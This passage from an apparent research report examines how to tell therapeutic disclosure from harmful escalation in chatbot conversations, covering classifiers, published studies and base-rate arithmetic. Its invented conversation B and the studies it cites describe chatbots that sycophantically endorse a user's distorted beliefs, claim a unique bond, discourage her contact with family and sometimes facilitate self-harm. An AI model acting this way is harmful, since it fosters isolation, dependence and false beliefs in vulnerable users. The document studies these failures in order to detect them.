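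A steep rise in disclosure can still be a reason to read a conversation. If the nurse goes from small talk to her worst memory in one evening, a reviewer should check whether she led the way and could go back to talking about her rota afterwards. The chatbot may instead have asked for something more private at every step and brought her back whenever she changed the subject.

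## Telling therapeutic openness from harmful escalation

A reviewer who opens a conversation because its disclosure depth rose steeply still has to decide whether it helped the user. Therapeutic openness is deep disclosure that helps a person understand something, cope with it or get support. Harmful escalation is deepening disclosure that the chatbot's conduct contributes to and that accompanies growing dependence, isolation, distress or distorted belief. Both can involve a person's most private thoughts and experiences, so the reviewer has to distinguish them by what happens to the person and what the chatbot does.

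Harmful escalation requires both a person who gets worse and a chatbot that contributes to it. If a user's marriage breaks down and she feels worse for a month while the chatbot responds attentively and encourages her to see a doctor, she needs help, but the chatbot hasn't escalated anything. If it flatters her and she takes no notice, it has behaved badly without harming her. People sometimes leave a useful therapy session in tears, so a reviewer who judged conversations by how users felt at the end would misjudge some of the best ones.

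### Two conversations with the same scores

Here are the nurse's messages in two invented conversations, with plausible scores on the 0–3 rubric from the study of career worries:

| Depth | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "I haven't told anyone, but I cry in the car before every shift." | "I haven't told anyone, but I cry in the car before every shift." |
| 3 | "I gave a patient the wrong dose in March, and I'm terrified of doing it again." | "I gave a patient the wrong dose in March, and I'm sure the whole ward despises me." |
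| 2 | "I've been too ashamed to tell even my sister." | "You're the only one I can talk to about it." |
| 1 | "I'm ringing my sister tonight." | "I'm telling my sister I'm busy tonight." |

In conversation A, the chatbot first asks what she dreads when she parks. When she mentions the wrong dose, it asks whether anyone at work has talked it through with her. After the third message, it asks whether telling her sister might be easier than she expects.

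In conversation B, the chatbot replies to the same opening by claiming to understand her better than anyone at work does. It then agrees that her colleagues must despise her, although it has no information about them. After the third message, it promises that it will always be there and adds that her sister would only judge her.

A scorer would give both sets of messages 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the average, the peak and every trajectory measure based on her scores would also be the same. Her last message is the clearest sign of which conversation helped, but it is also the shallowest, since both versions only mention a plan for the evening. It is still a weak sign, because she may really be busy, or the call to her sister may go badly.

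In conversation B, the nurse suggests that the ward despises her, and the chatbot agrees without ever making up an accusation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower people in real-world use, found that this kind of sycophantic validation was the most common way models distorted users' view of reality. The distortions were most often about what other people think or feel. Users often sought out such validation and built on it, and most of the conversation clusters in the analysis escalated. A reviewer who looked only for invented facts would therefore miss much of this distortion.

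### What therapists measure besides depth

Psychotherapy researchers face a similar difficulty, since a client can describe painful things for years without getting better. One of their answers is the Experiencing Scale, which Marjorie Klein and colleagues published in 1969. It rates how a client works with an experience rather than how private the experience is. At the first of its seven stages, the client talks about events as if the events had nothing to do with them. Around the middle, the client describes how the experience feels to them. From the fifth stage, the client asks questions about those feelings, and at the seventh, the client reaches a new understanding and applies it elsewhere in life.

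The scale can rank messages differently from a depth score. The car message has the highest depth score, but it would probably reach only about the third stage, because it reports a reaction to a situation without exploring it. A less private message, "It's the feeling I had before exams, so maybe I'm afraid of failing and not of the ward", would probably rate higher, because she is working out what she fears.

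In a 2017 meta-analysis of ten studies, Antonio Pascual-Leone and Nikita Yeryomenko found that clients with higher experiencing had fewer symptoms after treatment. The correlation was about .19, so experiencing accounted for less than 4% of the variation in symptoms. Some of that correlation could arise because clients who are already recovering find it easier to reflect.

Experiments on expressive writing show that disclosure can help a little even if nobody replies. In a 1986 experiment by James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall, students wrote about a traumatic experience for 15 minutes on each of four days. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 later experiments found a small average benefit, equivalent to a correlation of about .075. But these experiments limit people to a few short sessions, so they offer little support for confiding in a chatbot for hours every night.

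Pennebaker and colleagues developed the word-counting program LIWC partly to analyze expressive writing. In some early studies, people whose use of words such as "because" and "realize" increased over the sessions tended to improve more. LIWC counts these words consistently but ignores context, so it would also count "realize" in "I realize we're out of milk" as a sign of insight.

Co-rumination (repeatedly going over the same negative topics) is the clearest example of unproductive depth. Amanda Rose, who introduced the term in 2002, found that it was associated with closer friendships but also with more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A company that measured both depth and closeness could therefore mistake co-rumination for success.

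Trained raters usually assign the Experiencing stages, and questionnaires usually measure co-rumination. An LLM judge could apply either definition to a transcript, but neither seems to have a well-tested automatic scorer for chatbot conversations. In Kian and colleagues' study of therapy homework, human coders also rated something related, whether students engaged actively with the exercises, with a kappa of .61. The share of active turns rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot. Active engagement is closer to a measure of useful work than intimacy is, but the analysis didn't test whether the more active students felt any better.

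All these measures are weak when the danger is a distorted belief, because a false discovery can feel just like insight. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. People who believe they have made such a discovery may well use words like "because" and "realize". A measure of insight might distinguish reflection from brooding, but it can't show whether the new understanding is true.

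### Companionship, disclosure and well-being

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) is the largest study in this report to connect disclosure with well-being. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated their chats. They combined six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging into one well-being score. Using the chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among people more willing to disclose.

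The size of that difference depends on how the researchers identified companionship use. In one model, they counted the 11.8% of people who chose it as their main reason for using chatbots. Leaving out control variables such as age, the model is:

well-being = constant − 0.28 × companionship + 0.08 × disclosure − 0.38 × companionship × disclosure

Companionship is coded 1 for people who use chatbots mainly for company and 0 for everyone else. If disclosure is in standard deviations, as the paper's description of its coefficients suggests, companionship users with average willingness to disclose scored 0.28 lower on well-being than other users equally willing to disclose. At one standard deviation above average, the gap was 0.28 + 0.38 = 0.66. At one standard deviation below, it vanished or slightly reversed (−0.28 + 0.38 = +0.10). In this model, greater willingness to disclose was associated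 with lower well-being only among companionship users; among other users, it was associated with slightly higher well-being.

The other model used a broader definition, covering anyone who described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", which was 51.0% of people. In that model, the coefficient for the combination was −0.11 and not significant. The two results don't clearly conflict, because their margins of error overlap and the broader definition includes many people who use chatbots mostly for fun. But the −0.38 is best treated as a finding about a small group. A third model, based on the donated chats, did not produce a usable estimate for disclosure.

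Even the stronger result doesn't show that disclosing to a chatbot makes people unhappy. The disclosure score comes from the questionnaire on willingness to disclose, not from people's messages. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and they point out that people who feel worse may seek companionship and disclose more. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to disclose to chatbots, which fits that explanation.

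The donated chats contain better evidence of what a high score for a message means. Most high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, and 17.5% involved substance use. Apart from the confusion with role-play, these percentages may be too high for Character.AI users in general, because people with lower well-being were more likely to donate their chats, according to the study's supplement. Still, a high score often seems to identify someone who needs help. A bad reply may also put that person at risk, but the score doesn't show whether the chatbot gave one.

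### When most deep conversations are harmless

In an example with invented figures, a company has 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful, 1,800 are deep but benign, and 8,000 are shallow. It flags every conversation above a certain depth, which flags 90% of the harmful conversations, 80% of the deep benign ones and 2% of the shallow ones. The company then adds a check on the chatbot's conduct, which keeps 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones.

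| | Harmful | Deep and benign | Shallow | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 200 | 1,800 | 8,000 | |
| Flagged for depth | 180 | 1,440 | 160 | 180 / 1,780 = 10% |
| Flagged for depth and conduct | 144 | 144 | 16 | 144 / 304 = 47% |

A check on depth alone finds nine in ten of the harmful conversations, but only one in ten of its flags is correct, because deep disclosure, like rising depth, is too common among people who come to no harm. Adding the conduct check makes nearly half the flags correct, and the two checks together still find 144 of the 200 harmful conversations (72%).

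The gain is easiest to calculate with odds. Depth flags are right 180 times for every 1,600 times they are wrong, so the odds that a flag is correct are 0.1125. The conduct check keeps 80% of correct flags and 10% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by eight, to 0.9. About 47% of the remaining flags are therefore correct (0.9 / 1.9).

Depth is still worth including. If the company used only the conduct check on all 10,000 conversations, with the same error rates, it would find 160 of the harmful ones but also flag 980 harmless ones, so only 14% of its flags would be right.

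These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two checks make independent errors and that 2% of conversations are harmful. Both checks might wrongly flag the same murder story, one as a real confession and the other as real incitement. The conduct check would then remove fewer false flags. If it kept 30% of them instead of 10%, only 23% of the remaining flags would be right. If harm were rarer, with 20 harmful conversations in 10,000, both checks together would be right about 8% of the time.

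### Signs of reliance

A company could look for signs that a user has come to rely on the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers that OpenAI built for purposes like this, each an LLM judge with its own prompt. Five check whole conversations for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 check for more specific signs, such as a user's distress when the chatbot is unavailable or a chatbot's needy demands. Most of these 20 concern the user, and six concern only the chatbot.

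The specific classifiers run only if a related general classifier gives a positive result. This saves a lot of computing, but a needy demand goes undetected if the general classifiers don't classify the conversation as emotional. In the basic version, a single positive message marks the whole conversation as positive, which makes false positives more likely in long conversations. Phang and colleagues point this out and adjust for it in a further analysis.

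The classifiers were each tested on a small set of internal examples, and their results are presented as descriptive statistics, not as precise judgements of individual conversations. In a comparison of about 400 users, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but not necessarily harm, since a user can consider a chatbot a friend without being harmed by it.

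The month-long randomized trial described earlier provides a better test. Both user and chatbot messages triggered the classifiers more often in the group assigned personal prompts than in the other groups. Yet the revised analysis found no significant effect of topic on dependence. The classifiers seem to respond to emotional conversation whether or not dependence grows, which makes many of them too similar to a depth score to be a good second check.

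Patterns across many conversations may be more useful than single messages. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a given classifier rarely or never, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. One message about missing the chatbot is weak evidence of harm. The same message every day for a month is stronger evidence, though an illness or a breakup could also explain it. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a chatbot led someone to use it emotionally or responded to what the person already wanted.

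### Isolation, false beliefs and crisis

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of people who were harmed. They developed 28 codes for behaviour by the user or the chatbot. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code, using the three preceding messages as context. Most codes applied at a score of 7 or higher, but those about self-harm and violence required at least a 9.

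To check the model, three team members each labelled the same 20 messages per code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. The table shows the codes closest to the signals a company would need. "Confirmed" means that at least two of the three agreed with the model's flag.

| Code | Flags confirmed | Kappa, model and people | Kappa, among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feels isolated | 9 of 10 | .90 | .93 |
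| User has suicidal thoughts | 8 of 10 | .80 | .86 |
| Chatbot discourages self-harm | 7 of 10 | .70 | .93 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection | 7 of 11 | .61 | .56 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 9 of 12 | .49 | .60 |
| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | 3 of 10 | .30 | .48 |

Each figure is very uncertain because there are so few messages per code. But the model did best here on the two codes about the user's state, which are the least useful for telling the two conversations with the nurse apart. A user who says she feels alone needs support whether the chatbot is helping her find it or telling her that nobody else understands.

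Claims of a unique connection are much closer to what goes wrong in conversation B, but about a third of the model's flags for them were wrong, and the human raters often disagreed too. "I'm here for you" and "I'm the only one here for you" are easy to tell apart, but many real messages fall between them. The model's flags were right more often when the chatbot expressed romantic interest (11 of 12 confirmed) or claimed to be sentient (13 of 14). On a companion app, though, users may have asked for both as part of a story.

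A chatbot's endorsement of a false belief may be even harder to detect in ordinary conversations than in these logs. An annotator can tell that nobody has invented faster-than-light travel, but can't check whether the nurse's colleagues despise her. *Who's in Charge?* found that beliefs about other people, like hers, are the most common target of distortion. A judge would probably do better to check whether the chatbot claimed knowledge it couldn't have, since the study also found that false precision is a common mechanism of distortion.

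Failure to refer someone to help seems easier to detect, because a company can look for suicidal messages and check the replies. Two of the researchers reviewed all 81 messages the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. In the three messages after each confirmed message, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in about 66% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in about 56%, and facilitated or encouraged self-harm in about 10%.

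The 10% figure is the most alarming but also the least certain, because it represents about seven cases and depends on a code for which people confirmed only three flags in ten. Flags that directly follow a suicidal message are probably right more often than that, but the researchers didn't report checking them separately. The suicidal messages are also only those the model found, so people who hinted or used euphemisms may be missing. A reply that includes a referral isn't necessarily a good one. Many people in the study went through repeated crises, and the researchers conclude that giving out helpline numbers may not work for everyone.

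These logs can't be used to test how well any of the codes separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, because everyone in the study reported harm and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Two people also supplied nearly half of the messages. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe these participants and shouldn't be used to classify conversations as delusional. A useful next step would be to run the same model on the logs of equally heavy users who report no harm.

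### From flagged messages to flagged conversations

A check that seems accurate for single messages can still flag most conversations. On the randomly chosen messages, with all 28 codes pooled, Moore and colleagues' model found 76% of the cases that people had marked. It also flagged 11.8% of those they had not marked, and only 39% of its flags were right.

The conversations had a median length of 14 messages, about seven of them from the chatbot. Suppose a company uses one code with a false-positive rate of 11.8%, and a single flag is enough to flag a conversation. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in seven messages is:

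1 − (1 − .118)⁷ = .58

The check would flag 58% of harmless conversations, not the 10% in the invented example. Reaching 10% would require a false-positive rate of about 1.5% per message. Ordinary conversations should produce fewer near misses than these logs, so the real figure might be lower, but long conversations would still get more false flags than short ones.

Requiring three flagged messages out of seven would reduce the share of harmless conversations flagged to about 4%, but the check would then miss a chatbot that caused harm in a single reply. That trade-off may be acceptable for signs of isolation, which usually build up over many messages. Requiring three messages would be a bad idea for encouragement of suicide, where one is enough reason to act.

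### What a false alarm costs

In the invented example, the two checks together produce 160 false alarms, and 144 of them involve people who confided something deep and were not harmed by the chatbot. If their conversations resembled the high-disclosure ones on Character.AI, about 26 would involve suicidal thoughts. A company that ended flagged conversations would cut these people off, possibly just after they had told someone for the first time.

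Discouraging disclosure could do real harm. Moore and colleagues cite clinical research in which talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients, so avoiding the subject is not a safe default. Someone who confides and gets a warning in return may also conclude that the subject is forbidden and say less next time, to people as well as to chatbots. The harm would probably be greatest for people with few others to tell, since they were more willing to disclose to chatbots.

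Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how its benefit in a harmful conversation compares with its cost in a harmless one. If a share *p* of flags is right, the response does more good than harm overall when:

benefit / cost > (1 − *p*) / *p*

Acting on depth alone is justified only if the benefit of acting on a harmful conversation is at least 1,600 / 180 = 8.9 times the harm of acting on a harmless one. Adding the conduct check lowers that ratio to 160 / 144 = 1.1. Asking the nurse whether she has told anyone else does so little harm that depth alone might justify it. Having a stranger read her conversation requires much better evidence, because it exposes what she said in confidence. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and step in directly. That might save lives, but with these figures, more than half of the conversations they read would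 be harmless even with the conduct check.

Unlike a depth score, a conduct check also makes it possible to correct the chatbot without interrupting the user. If a draft reply includes the claim that the nurse's sister would only judge her, the software can replace the reply before she sees it. If the check flags a harmless reply by mistake, she gets a slightly blander one and can continue talking about the ward.
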